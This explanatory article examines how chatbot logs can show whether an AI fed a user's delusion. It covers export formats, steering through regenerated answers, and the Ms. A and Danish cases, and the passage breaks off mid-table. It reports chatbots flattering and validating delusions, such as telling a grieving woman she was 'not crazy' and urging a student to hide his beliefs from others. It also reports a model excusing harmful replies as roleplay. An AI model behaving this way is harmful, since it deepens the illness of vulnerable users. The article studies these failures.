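# Chatbot transcripts as evidence in cases of delusion: what came first, and what the model contributed

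## What a chatbot transcript can and cannot record

A chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including delusions, dependency and suicide. The term "AI psychosis", used in headlines, is not a formal diagnosis.

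A doctor treating a delusional patient usually has to reconstruct the origin of the belief from what the patient and the family remember. If the patient developed the belief in conversation with a chatbot, the software has often saved both sides of the exchange. This record, whole or in part, is called a transcript or log. It may help to establish how the user was affected by what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. It may also show whether validation (messages that affirm, praise or support the user's belief) came before escalation, meaning that the belief became more extreme, or that the person held it more firmly or acted on it further. How much a log can settle depends on the illness, which may begin outside the conversation, and on the form in which the log survives.

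### Delusion, psychosis and mania

The American Psychiatric Association defines delusions as fixed beliefs that persist despite conflicting evidence. They differ in theme (persecution, grandeur, love), how strongly the person holds them, how much they affect behaviour and how much distress they cause. Psychosis is a broader loss of touch with reality, in which delusions often occur alongside hallucinations and disordered thought. It is not itself a diagnosis. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression can all cause it, as can brain injuries, infections and poisons (Dolan, *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice*, 2025). Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, with little need for sleep, rapid speech and often an inflated sense of self-importance. It is a feature of bipolar disorder and can involve delusions.

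The onset of a delusion is hard to date. Bad sleep, withdrawal or a new preoccupation may come weeks before any belief that an outsider would call delusional. The person takes the delusion for a discovery and has no reason to note the day it stopped being reasonable. Relatives see behaviour rather than belief, and may date the illness from the first incident that frightened them. Looking back, a family that has come to blame the chatbot will remember the evenings at the keyboard better than the odd remarks that came before them.

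*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, plots the onset of harm for only the 86 cases that had a month and a year. Even a month is too coarse to show whether the onset came before or after a particular reply that month. The heaviest user among the nineteen people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, or roughly 6,000 a month. A log with timestamps can show to the minute when a user typed a belief, but the user may have come to hold it much earlier.

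### Symptom, trigger or aggravating factor

In an interview reported in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist and computational-health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes three ways heavy chatbot use and psychosis might be related. Heavy use could be a symptom. One of Sarma's patients takes many showers when becoming manic, but the showers do not cause the mania. The chatbot could also trigger psychosis in someone who might otherwise never have had it, as lack of sleep and some drugs can. Or it could be an aggravating factor in people already disposed to the illness, who then fall ill sooner or more severely than they otherwise would.

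Each possibility implies a different order of events. If heavy use is a symptom, the user's messages should show signs of illness before the chatbot has endorsed anything, such as a strange belief that has already formed, mentions of sleepless nights, or abrupt changes of subject. The number of messages should rise with those signs or after them. If the chatbot is a trigger, the log should begin with ordinary use, then show the chatbot validating an idea the user held lightly or not at all, and only then show escalation. If the chatbot is an aggravating factor, a mild form of the belief should appear early, and escalation should speed up once the chatbot starts validating it.

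A real log can closely match one of these patterns without settling what caused the delusion, because what comes first need not be a cause. For example, someone sliding into mania may talk to a chatbot until four in the morning out of the same restlessness that makes Sarma's patient shower. If the restlessness comes before the delusion, the log will contain weeks of heavy use followed by a delusional belief, which is the order the trigger hypothesis predicts. This would be reverse causation, in which the heavy use looks like the cause of the illness but is an early sign of it.

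Chatbot use and delusion may also share a cause. Sleeplessness, a stimulant or a bereavement can lead a person to use the chatbot at night and also make that person more prone to delusion. The Californian patient described by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) had all three at once. The transcript may contain little of this, since users seldom tell a chatbot about their prescriptions unless the subject comes up.

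The aggravating-factor hypothesis implies that the same person, without the chatbot or with different replies from it, would have been less ill or become ill later. No transcript can show what would have happened in those circumstances. A belief that grows faster after the chatbot validates it fits the hypothesis, but untreated psychosis can also worsen quickly without encouragement from anyone.

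The order of messages is more useful for ruling out explanations. If a user describes a fully formed delusion in the first message of a complete record, no earlier reply can have caused it, although later replies may have strengthened it. If the chatbot is the first to suggest that the user is under surveillance, and nothing the user supplied had pointed that way, the suggestion did not start with the user. Both inferences require that nothing is missing from the record before the relevant passage. They also benefit from evidence outside the log, and UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records.

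### A poisoning without a log

A case from a Seattle hospital shows how much is lost when doctors have no transcript. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to the emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. The doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic. His blood tests pointed to bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. The psychosis subsided over three weeks in hospital, and he was still stable without medication two weeks after discharge.

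Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harm that table salt (sodium chloride) does and noticed that the literature dealt only with reducing sodium. He decided on a personal experiment to remove the chloride instead. For three months he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online, after consulting ChatGPT, where he had read that bromide can replace chloride.

Bromide poisoning explains the patient's psychosis well enough, but ChatGPT's part in his taking bromide is less certain. His doctors had no access to the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They concede that they will never know for certain what their patient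 read, because each response is unique and builds on what came before it. They suspect that the passage he remembered was about another use of the chemicals, such as cleaning.

With the log, they could have checked whether he ever mentioned eating bromide, and whether he or ChatGPT named it first. They could also have checked whether he ignored a warning or kept asking until he got an answer he liked. They might even have found suspicion of the neighbour in messages he sent before the first dose, which would have been evidence that bromide was not its only cause.

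Without a log, accounts of the case can substitute the doctors' experiment for the patient's conversation. Dolan writes that the model "reportedly" offered the man bromide without flagging health risks or asking why he wanted a substitute. In the case report, those details come from the doctors' own test, and Dolan later concedes that the team cannot confirm the wording or order of the messages. Asked about the case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

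### Four kinds of record

When a log exists, it usually reaches a doctor, a journalist or a court in one of four forms. A screenshot is a picture of part of a conversation. A shared link leads to a web page, created by the user, that shows one conversation to anyone who has the address. A full export is a file of all saved conversations that the user can download from the provider. The fourth form is the provider's own records. The table shows what each form contains for ChatGPT. "Not documented" means that OpenAI's help pages on the subject do not make clear whether the form contains the item.

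| | Screenshot | Shared link (personal account) | Full export | Provider's own records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of each message | Only if on screen | Not documented | Yes, in the data file | Presumably at least what the export holds |
| Model version | Only if on screen | Not documented | Yes, in the data file | Presumably at least what the export holds |
| Edited prompts | Only the version on screen | Not documented | Yes, as branches | Presumably at least what the export holds |
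| Regenerated answers, abandoned branches | Only the version on screen | Not documented | Yes, as branches | Presumably at least what the export holds |
| Custom instructions | No, unless the user captures the settings page | No | Yes; earlier versions unclear | Yes; earlier versions unclear |
| Memory from earlier chats | Only what the screen displays | Memory sources left out | Saved-memory updates, yes; newer background memory not documented | Logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days; otherwise not documented |
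| Deleted chats | Yes, if the picture came first | No; the link disappears with the chat | No | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Temporary chats | Yes, if someone took a picture | Not documented | Apparently not, unless saved | A copy for up to 30 days |

The screenshot is the poorest of these records, and the person who takes it decides where it begins and ends. Researchers also find it hard to use. Moore and colleagues left out logs they could not easily parse, including image files. A screenshot's one advantage is that it does not depend on the account, so it survives after the user deletes the conversation.

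OpenAI introduced shared links to replace screenshots, according to its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*. A link to a whole chat shows the conversation up to the moment of sharing, while a link created from a single answer can be limited to that answer. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, later messages do not appear on a personal account's link unless the user updates it, so the same link can show different messages at different times. If the user deletes the conversation or the account, the link stops working, but a reader who has continued the conversation in another account keeps a copy there.

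OpenAI's pages about shared links do not state whether a viewer can see the details that matter most for the order of events: the time of each message, which model wrote the replies, and whether the user edited a prompt or regenerated an answer. According to the older FAQ, a link includes the "entire history of prompts / responses" up to the point of sharing, but the example there is a sequence of ten prompts with no branches.

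The full export is far richer, though OpenAI's description does not show this. *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a compressed folder with a viewer and the conversations in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, but does not mention timestamps, model versions or branches. Knowledge of these details comes from researchers who have asked people to donate their exports. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 300 users, who had obtained them through the right of access in European data protection law. The files gave each message an identifier, a creation time and the name of the model. They also listed the answers the user had rated and the conversations the user had shared, so an investigator with the export can see which conversations the owner chose to make public.

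Moore and colleagues report that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, with each message attached to the one before it. When a user asks for a new answer to the same prompt, the new answer is attached to that prompt beside the old one. When a user edits an earlier message, a new branch starts at that point. The file can also contain hidden messages, typically system or tool messages, which the user never sees but which can influence the reply. To read the tree as a conversation, someone has to choose a path through it. Moore and colleagues started from the message that the export marks as current and traced the conversation back to its beginning. Where no message was marked, they took the deepest branch. They left out the other branches and the hidden messages. This is a reasonable way to recover what the user finally had on the screen, but it discards the evidence of how the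 user got there.

Donated logs also often contain less than a full export. Of the nineteen that Moore and colleagues analysed, ten were JSON files, one was a web page, two were word-processor documents and six were PDFs, which had no message timestamps. Five of the nineteen people supplied only one conversation, and for nine of the nineteen the researchers could not tell which model had written the replies. An export made today may also differ from those in these studies, which date from 2025 and early 2026, because OpenAI does not commit to a format.

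A ChatGPT export does not include conversations that the user deleted before requesting it, and OpenAI does not state whether a deletion leaves any trace in the file. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats stay out of the chat history unless the user saves them. Unsaved temporary chats are presumably missing from the export, since it consists of the chat history and related account data, but the export page does not cover them.

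OpenAI's own records must contain at least what goes into an export, but the company's help pages do not describe what else they contain. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat that the user deletes disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. Neither the user nor the company's support staff can restore a deleted chat. If a family learns of the conversations two months after a crisis, the deleted ones are probably gone unless OpenAI had to keep them for security or legal reasons.

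### Steering that the visible conversation hides

Steering is anything a user does that makes a certain kind of reply more likely. Some steering is visible in the transcript, as when a user asks the chatbot to play a prophet. Other kinds leave little or no trace in it, and the clearest example is regenerating an answer.

Suppose a woman named Anna tells a chatbot that the streetlight outside her window flickers whenever she thinks of her dead father, and asks what that could mean. The chatbot answers that the lamp is probably failing and asks how she has been sleeping. Anna presses the button for a new answer four times. The second answer explains how easily people notice coincidences. The third offers condolences but no view about the lamp. The fourth briefly describes folk beliefs about signs from the dead and remarks that no evidence supports them. The fifth tells her that she perceives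 what others miss and that the light is responding to her. Anna replies to this one, asking what the light wants to tell her.

The export shows five answers to Anna's question, and the conversation continues only from the fifth. Anna had read four answers that did not endorse the delusional idea, and had asked for another after each one. The single visible branch contains only her open question, an extraordinary claim from the chatbot, and a follow-up in which she has accepted the claim. A reader who goes by the order of the messages will conclude that the chatbot introduced the idea and Anna took it up, which is correct as a description of those three messages but leaves out the four earlier answers and her repeated requests.

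Suppose each answer has an independent chance *p* of being flattering in this way. If the user is willing to look at up to *n* answers and stops at the first flattering one, the chance that the visible branch contains flattery is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in five and *n* at five, that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Over ten such questions, the model would flatter Anna about twice if she took the first answer each time, but the branch she leaves behind would contain between six and seven flattering answers on average. To somebody who reads only that branch, the chatbot seems to keep returning to the flickering light whatever she asks, although much of that repetition comes from her selection.

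The selection also affects later replies, because the model produces them from text that includes the chosen answer but not the four rejected ones. After several rounds, the model has already called the light a message earlier in the conversation, so *p* itself may rise and Anna may no longer need the button. At that point Anna and the chatbot are reinforcing each other, although the visible branch makes it look as if the chatbot led from the start.

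This does not absolve the model, which wrote the sentence to a grieving person who had asked about signs from her father. Another user might have received that answer first. People also regenerate answers because a reply stalled or was too long, and some may do it to get a blunter opinion. The abandoned branches offer a way to check whether a user was steering the conversation. Five answers to one prompt within two minutes, with the sober ones dropped, are evidence that Anna was steering and of how much she already wanted to believe. A count of validating messages that uses only one branch per conversation cannot distinguish answers selected this way from answers the model gave first. How much this matters depends on how often such users regenerate.

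A user who gets a sceptical answer can also edit the question and resend it, and the model will answer as if the first attempt had never happened. The visible branch then contains only the wording that got the answer the user wanted.

Custom instructions are directions that the user writes once in the settings, up to 1,500 characters in each of the longer fields, and that apply across chats. If Anna had written there that the chatbot should speak as a spirit guide and never express doubt, that would affect every reply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that people viewing a shared link cannot see the instructions, but that the export includes them. The page is unclear about when changes take effect. One passage says they apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, while another says they apply only to future conversations. This makes it harder to establish which instructions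 were in force when the chatbot gave a particular reply.

Memory makes it harder to tell whether the user or the chatbot is leading the conversation. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved facts, files and connected apps when it answers. If Anna had talked about the streetlight in March, she might start a new conversation in April with just a greeting, and the chatbot might mention the light in its reply. A reader who has only the April conversation would think the chatbot had raised the subject unprompted.

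Exports can preserve some record of what ChatGPT saved to memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found memory updates in donated exports under the name of an internal tool, "bio", and traced each one to the user message that triggered it. Only 84 of the 2,050 entries, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT initiated the rest. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied a larger set of exports from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that more than 95 per cent of entries were saved without a request. The system therefore usually selected what to keep, though most of the content came from users: Dash and colleagues judged 84 per cent of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had written. Zaman and Hoque also report that passing mentions of symptoms became lasting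 diagnostic traits in the stored profile.

A "bio" entry records when a memory was saved, but the documentation offers little help in identifying which later replies drew on it. OpenAI can display a list of sources below a personalised reply, but it acknowledges in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the list may not show every factor, and it omits the list from shared links. A newer system, announced in *Dreaming*, synthesises memory across conversations so that new ones start from shared context. OpenAI does not state whether an export contains the result. Even with memory switched off, replies may depend on earlier chats, because OpenAI may use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, which may well include conversations with people in a psychotic crisis.

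The model's influence on the user is easier to find, as long as it appears as words on the screen. Karnam and colleagues looked for turns in which ChatGPT proposed where the conversation should go next. Their 300 users followed such a suggestion in 18.3 per cent of turns and ignored one in 24.6 per cent; in the remaining 57.1 per cent ChatGPT made none. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent over the period studied, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. These suggestions remain visible in a single branch, a shared link or a well-cropped screenshot, but answers the user rejected and the user's standing instructions usually do not. When both the user and the chatbot steered a conversation, a partial record will therefore often overstate how much the chatbot led.

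## A woman in California who asked ChatGPT to find her dead brother

Chatbots sometimes steer users explicitly, and even an incomplete log can show it. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who asked ChatGPT to help her reach her dead brother. It told her part of what she wanted was impossible but helped her with the rest. Several hours after it assured her she was not crazy, she was in a psychiatric hospital. Three months later she became delusional again while using a newer model, so her two episodes can also be compared.

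### From a question to a conviction

Ms. A worked in medicine and had diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never been manic or psychotic. The only family history in the report is her mother's anxiety disorder and a grandfather's obsessive-compulsive disorder. She had worked with large language models, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT, as a student and in her job, but had never used a chatbot.

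After an on-call shift left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit", she asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about some mundane matters and about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". As far as the published account shows, this idea was hers, since Pierre and colleagues quote no earlier message in which ChatGPT suggested it.

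During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about her brother, pressed it to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT told her that it would never be a substitute for him and ruled out a "full consciousness download". It otherwise complied, producing a long list of "digital footprints" from his online presence and telling her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". With these, it said, she could build an AI that sounded like him and talked to her in a "real-feeling" way.

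The claim about tools was partly true. AI programs that imitate the dead exist and are called "griefbots", according to a MedPage Today article reposted by Awesome Capital, *You're Not Crazy* (2025). But ChatGPT was describing an imitation that Ms. A could build, whereas she hoped to find something her brother had already made. The offer did not correct that hope, and the list of footprints gave her places to look. Pierre and colleagues do not report whether the footprints were real.

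She became increasingly convinced that her brother had left a digital persona she could speak to. At that stage ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." It added that the door had not locked and was waiting for her "to knock again in the right rhythm". The image of a lock builds on her own request to "unlock" something, but the knock and the rhythm appear in none of her quoted messages. They imply that there is something behind the door, so ChatGPT was adding to the story as well as going along with it.

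When she reached the hospital several hours later, she was agitated and speaking rapidly, and her thoughts jumped from one subject to the next. She believed she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. There is no mention of a test in the quoted replies, although the advice to find the right rhythm could have suggested one.

According to Pierre and colleagues, her conviction was already growing when ChatGPT told her she was not crazy. That reply therefore cannot have started the belief, though it may have strengthened it. If a reply did start the belief, it was an earlier one, such as the list of footprints.

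### The first appearance of the idea

Pierre dates the belief more narrowly than the case report does. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Pierre states that "the idea only arose during the night of immersive chatbot use" and had no precursor. In the case report, Ms. A is already looking for an AI version of her brother when she first uses GPT-4o, before the second sleepless night. Pierre may mean only the belief that she could talk to her brother, since a bereaved sister can wonder, without being delusional, whether he left a digital trace.

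The wording of her messages makes the dates harder to establish. Live Science prints more of one prompt from the sleepless night, which opens with "Help me talk to him again" and, after an omission, continues "Use magical realism energy to unlock what I'm supposed to find." The case report uses "talk to him again" and "supposed to find" to describe her first use of the chatbot, and places only the "magical realism energy" in the later night. All the phrases may come from a single message. If so, her first questions could have been much more tentative than the case report suggests, and she could have begun to feel that she was meant to find something only after hours of conversation with GPT-4o. That message's timestamp would probably settle this, but neither account gives it.

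### Details, fiction and persistence

Ms. A's requests illustrate the most common forms of visible steering, one of which is supplying details. The more she told the chatbot about her brother, the more specific its answers about him could become, and a user may mistake specific answers for knowledge. A reader with the whole log could check which of the "digital footprints" were new to her and which repeated what she had typed.

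Asking for magical realism "energy" can also lead the model to write fiction. In magical realism, impossible things happen in an ordinary setting and the narrator reports them as fact, so the reply may not mark where the fiction ends. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It tested various models on excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. One of the models, from the Qwen family, produced readable reasoning before each answer, in which it frequently justified harmful replies as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. GPT-4o produces no such reasoning, so nobody can check whether it treated Ms. A's request as a story.

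The fictional register also makes delusional replies harder to count. In the codebook for their study of donated logs, Moore and colleagues count a chatbot message as endorsing a delusion only if the endorsement seems sincere rather than figurative, hypothetical or narrative. A careful coder might leave out the door that waits for the right knock because it is a figure of speech, even though Ms. A, according to López González, believed it.

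She also persisted after a refusal, and experiments give some idea of how often that works. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) asked models from eight families a question and then pushed them towards a different answer for three turns. Plain repetition worked 15 per cent of the time, and emotional appeals did slightly worse. The kind of question mattered much more than the tactic. The models almost always stuck to well-established facts, and on puzzles they gave way more often when the user's claim took more work to refute.

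ChatGPT's replies to Ms. A show a similar pattern. It resisted her on the consciousness download, which is plainly impossible, but yielded on what her brother might have left online, which it could not easily rule out. If the laboratory result applies to her case, the subject of her request may have mattered more than how hard she pressed. Whether it applies is very uncertain, because the experiments did not involve a grieving person who stayed up all night.

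Ms. A's case differs in one respect from the usual picture of a model that gives in to pressure. *SPINE* (2026), a test of models under sustained pressure, records a collapse only when a model first states the correct position and then abandons it. ChatGPT stated two correct positions and, in the published lines, never retracted either, but it encouraged her before and after these warnings. A count of retractions would miss this, and so would a check for whether the chatbot had warned her. *SPINE* also found that models resist unethical requests better than questions with a false premise. It suggests that training penalises harmful endorsements but does not teach a model to maintain a factual claim when a user persists. Ms. A's request rested on a false premise and would not have looked unethical.

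### Whether steering lessens the model's contribution

Ms. A brought up her brother's digital survival, chose the magical tone and carried on despite two accurate warnings. A novelist writing a ghost story could have sent the same prompt and welcomed the answer about the door. She later described GPT-5 as "much harder to manipulate", which implies she thought she had been manipulating GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's replies mostly returned what she had put in, they are weak evidence that the model was leading her. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that talking to one of these products is "essentially chatting with yourself", often in an amplified or elaborated way.

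But different models respond differently to the same steering. In *DelusionEval*, every model received the same messages from real users, together with the original chatbot's earlier replies. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, in about 50 per cent of the scored cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so in about 16 per cent. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent fifteen models the same script of 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user drifting into psychosis. GPT-4o first described the user's state in clinical terms on day 22 and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, while four models never did. Each model went through the script only once, so the exact days mean little, but the spread is wide and cannot be explained by the user's words, which were identical for every model.

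These experiments are a limited guide to Ms. A's case because the scripted user sends the same next message whatever the model answers. A real user might accept a firm refusal and go to bed, or might rephrase the request to get around it.

Steering the chatbot can also be part of the illness. A person who has missed two nights of sleep and is sliding into psychosis is likely to press, see hidden meanings and reject a dull answer. The users who push hardest may therefore include those whom a compliant reply can hurt most. Technical knowledge did not protect Ms. A. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, a letter replying to the case report, Jutla (2026) points out that she understood language models well, and argues that a conversational interface persuades even people who know better. Jutla objects to the report's suggestion that better "AI literacy" could prevent such cases,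 comparing this to how the gambling industry directed attention towards problem gamblers and away from its own products.

Because Ms. A steered the conversation by asking for magic, the reply about the door is poor evidence that GPT-4o would have given a similar reply to someone who had not. But her request does not show that the reply affected her less. Her request and the model's compliance may both have been necessary for what happened, in which case attributing more of the outcome to one does not mean attributing less to the other. On the published evidence, she supplied the idea, and ChatGPT supplied material and reassurance that helped her believe it.

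### The second episode, with GPT-5

She recovered in hospital on cariprazine, an antipsychotic. After discharge, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped cariprazine and restarted venlafaxine and methylphenidate. She went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, instructed it to give her a form of therapy and talked to it at length about a man she was getting to know. Her account had meanwhile moved automatically to GPT-5. Then she lost sleep while travelling by air, and the delusions came back.

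| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Limited sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant and antidepressant | Taking both | Taking both again after a break |
| Antipsychotic | None listed | Stopped after the first discharge |
| Earlier psychosis | None | One episode |
| Delusions | She could communicate with her brother; ChatGPT was testing her | She was in communication with her brother; ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone |
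| Encouragement from ChatGPT, according to the authors | It validated, reinforced and encouraged the delusion | Largely absent |
| Time in hospital | Seven days | Three days |

Comparing Ms. A's two episodes avoids many of the differences that spoil comparisons between patients. Her genes, her brother's death and her lifelong leaning towards what she called "magical thinking" were the same both times. She became delusional the second time with little validation from the chatbot, so validation was not necessary for that episode.

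The model's compliance may still have been necessary for the first episode. The belief about her brother already existed by the second, and a delusion may need less encouragement to return than to form. The second hospital stay was shorter, perhaps because a less compliant model did less damage, or because the doctors already knew that cariprazine worked. During the first stay, they had tried two other antipsychotics before it.

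Too much else changed between the episodes to attribute the difference between them to the model. She no longer had the protection of an antipsychotic. Venlafaxine, like other antidepressants, can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and her first discharge papers listed bipolar disorder as a possibility still to rule out. Lack of sleep preceded both episodes and is a strong candidate for a common cause. Brás, Costa and colleagues (2022) note in *ONLY IN DREAMS* that sleep loss can produce hallucinations and delusions even in healthy people. In *Sleep disruptions and the pathway to psychosis*, Kim, Prasad and colleagues describe a patient with no psychiatric history who became acutely psychotic amid disturbed sleep.

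The evidence linking the stimulant to psychosis is weaker than its place in the list of risk factors suggests. In a meta-analysis of 16 studies that Lampropoulou summarises in *Clinical research updates*, 2.76 per cent of people who took stimulants for ADHD developed psychotic symptoms, but that figure does not show how many would have done so without the drugs. *Methylphenidate Treatment and Risk of Psychotic Disorder* reports no association between methylphenidate after a childhood diagnosis of ADHD and later psychosis. *Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults* covers people who had already been psychotic, as Ms. A had by then. Their risk with methylphenidate was 1.07 times the comparison risk, a difference chance could explain. These results are averages, so they do not show what the drug does to someone who has also been awake for 36 hours.

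It is also uncertain how much the model itself changed. Ms. A's impression that GPT-5 was harder to manipulate agrees with most tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found about three times as much sycophancy, escalation and similar behaviour in GPT-4o as in GPT-5 during simulated conversations in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. The gap was less clear on single prompts. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that psychotic content raised the odds of an inappropriate answer about 14-fold for GPT-4o and 9-fold for GPT-5, but the margins of error overlapped widely.

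There was also more than one version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 15 August version scored 0.273 and the 3 October version scored 0.926 on a deliberately hard set of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. A score of 1 would mean that no answer broke the company's rules. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 39 per cent fewer undesired responses, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The case report gives no dates, so Ms. A could have been using either version.

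Before the October update, a determined user could lead GPT-5 to support a delusion. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes a 116-turn conversation from September 2025 in which one of the researchers played a vulnerable man. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious and was helping him collect evidence that reality is a simulation.

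The comparison also has a simpler gap, because Pierre and colleagues mention a review only of the logs leading up to the first admission and quote no reply from GPT-5. Their judgement that the second set of delusions arose "largely without encouragement" may rest on logs they do not describe or on what Ms. A told them. She had come to suspect ChatGPT of taking over her phone, so her memory of its behaviour would need checking against the logs.

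### Coincidence or mediation

Pierre and colleagues offer two readings of the case. The first is that the chatbot's role may be more coincidental than causal. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and a patient who is becoming psychotic for other reasons will now often have access to a chatbot. They think the second admission supports this reading. They also apply it to chatbots that merely encourage or worsen an existing delusion, which is too broad a use of "coincidental", because a reply that worsens a delusion is one of its causes even if the illness began for other reasons. In Sarma's scheme, such a reply is an aggravating factor.

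The second reading is that the chatbot helps produce the delusion. People treat a chatbot like a person, and because it tends to agree with them, it can repeatedly confirm a strange idea. Psychotic patients sometimes believe that a television is sending them messages, but the television does not answer them. Pierre and colleagues conclude from Ms. A's logs that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions.

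If the long conversations were a mediator, meaning a step through which an earlier cause takes effect, then grief and sleeplessness led to the conversations, and the conversations led to the delusion. The quoted replies are evidence that the conversations shaped what she believed, because they bear directly on her hope of hearing from her brother. They are much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Her doctors' preferred diagnoses are a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis driven by lack of sleep and overactivity, and either could have produced a delusion about something else. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, recommended careful timelines for such cases in an email to Live Science.

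The published report doesn't contain enough detail for such a timeline. It runs to three pages and quotes only a few lines and phrases from what its authors call extensive logs, with no message times. It also doesn't mention regenerated answers or custom instructions, which could have hidden further steering. In the key sentence, the report says that "although" ChatGPT gave its warnings, it produced the list of footprints, which leaves open which came first. Later accounts give an order. López González places the request for magical realism before the talk of resurrection tools. Live Science places the warning first and says the replies grew more affirming through the night. Both drew on interviews with the report's authors and may well be right, but readers cannot check the order of events in Ms. A's case. In simulated conversations, Kirgis and colleagues saw a drift similar to the one Live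 Science describes, with GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaking at the fourth of twenty turns and then declining.

The most useful missing message is the one she sent just before ChatGPT told her that she was not crazy. If she had asked whether she was losing her mind, she still had doubts, and the chatbot reassured her when a different reply might have led her to see a doctor or get some sleep. If she had said that she had found her brother, the reassurance did not create the belief, because she already held it.

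## A Danish student whose log was read months after his discharge

In a Danish case, unlike Ms. A's, the dates in the log can be roughly compared with the course of the illness. A man in his twenties spent five days in a psychiatric ward with mania and delusions. Months later his psychiatrist read his full ChatGPT log, and in August 2026 the psychiatrist and a colleague posted a case report. Neither the patient nor his family had a history of mental illness. He took no medication or drugs and drank little, which removes several explanations that complicate Ms. A's case.

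### Two accounts of the same months

His family brought him to the psychiatric emergency department the same day he contacted several prominent politicians. He believed politicians were calling on him through the media to help the country, and he compared himself to Winston Churchill. A few days earlier, sensing that something major was about to happen on the stock market, he had spent two days roaming the grounds of the national parliament until the security and intelligence service asked him to leave.

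He told emergency department staff that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, but they did not ask him more about it. On the ward he became agitated and threw water at a doctor. The doctors detained him under the Danish Mental Health Act and injected him with lorazepam, a sedative, against his will.

The log also covered an earlier period. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks until he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the newspaper *Weekendavisen*. He began writing to it far more, and came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement rooted in a force as old as the universe. He and ChatGPT called it "the Herd". He thought the movement enabled him to predict the stock market and protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT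 encouraged these ideas, connected them to news events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

| Time | Family and hospital | Log and the patient's later account |
|---|---|---|
| About three months before admission | No change reported | He uploads the diary and starts writing to ChatGPT intensively |
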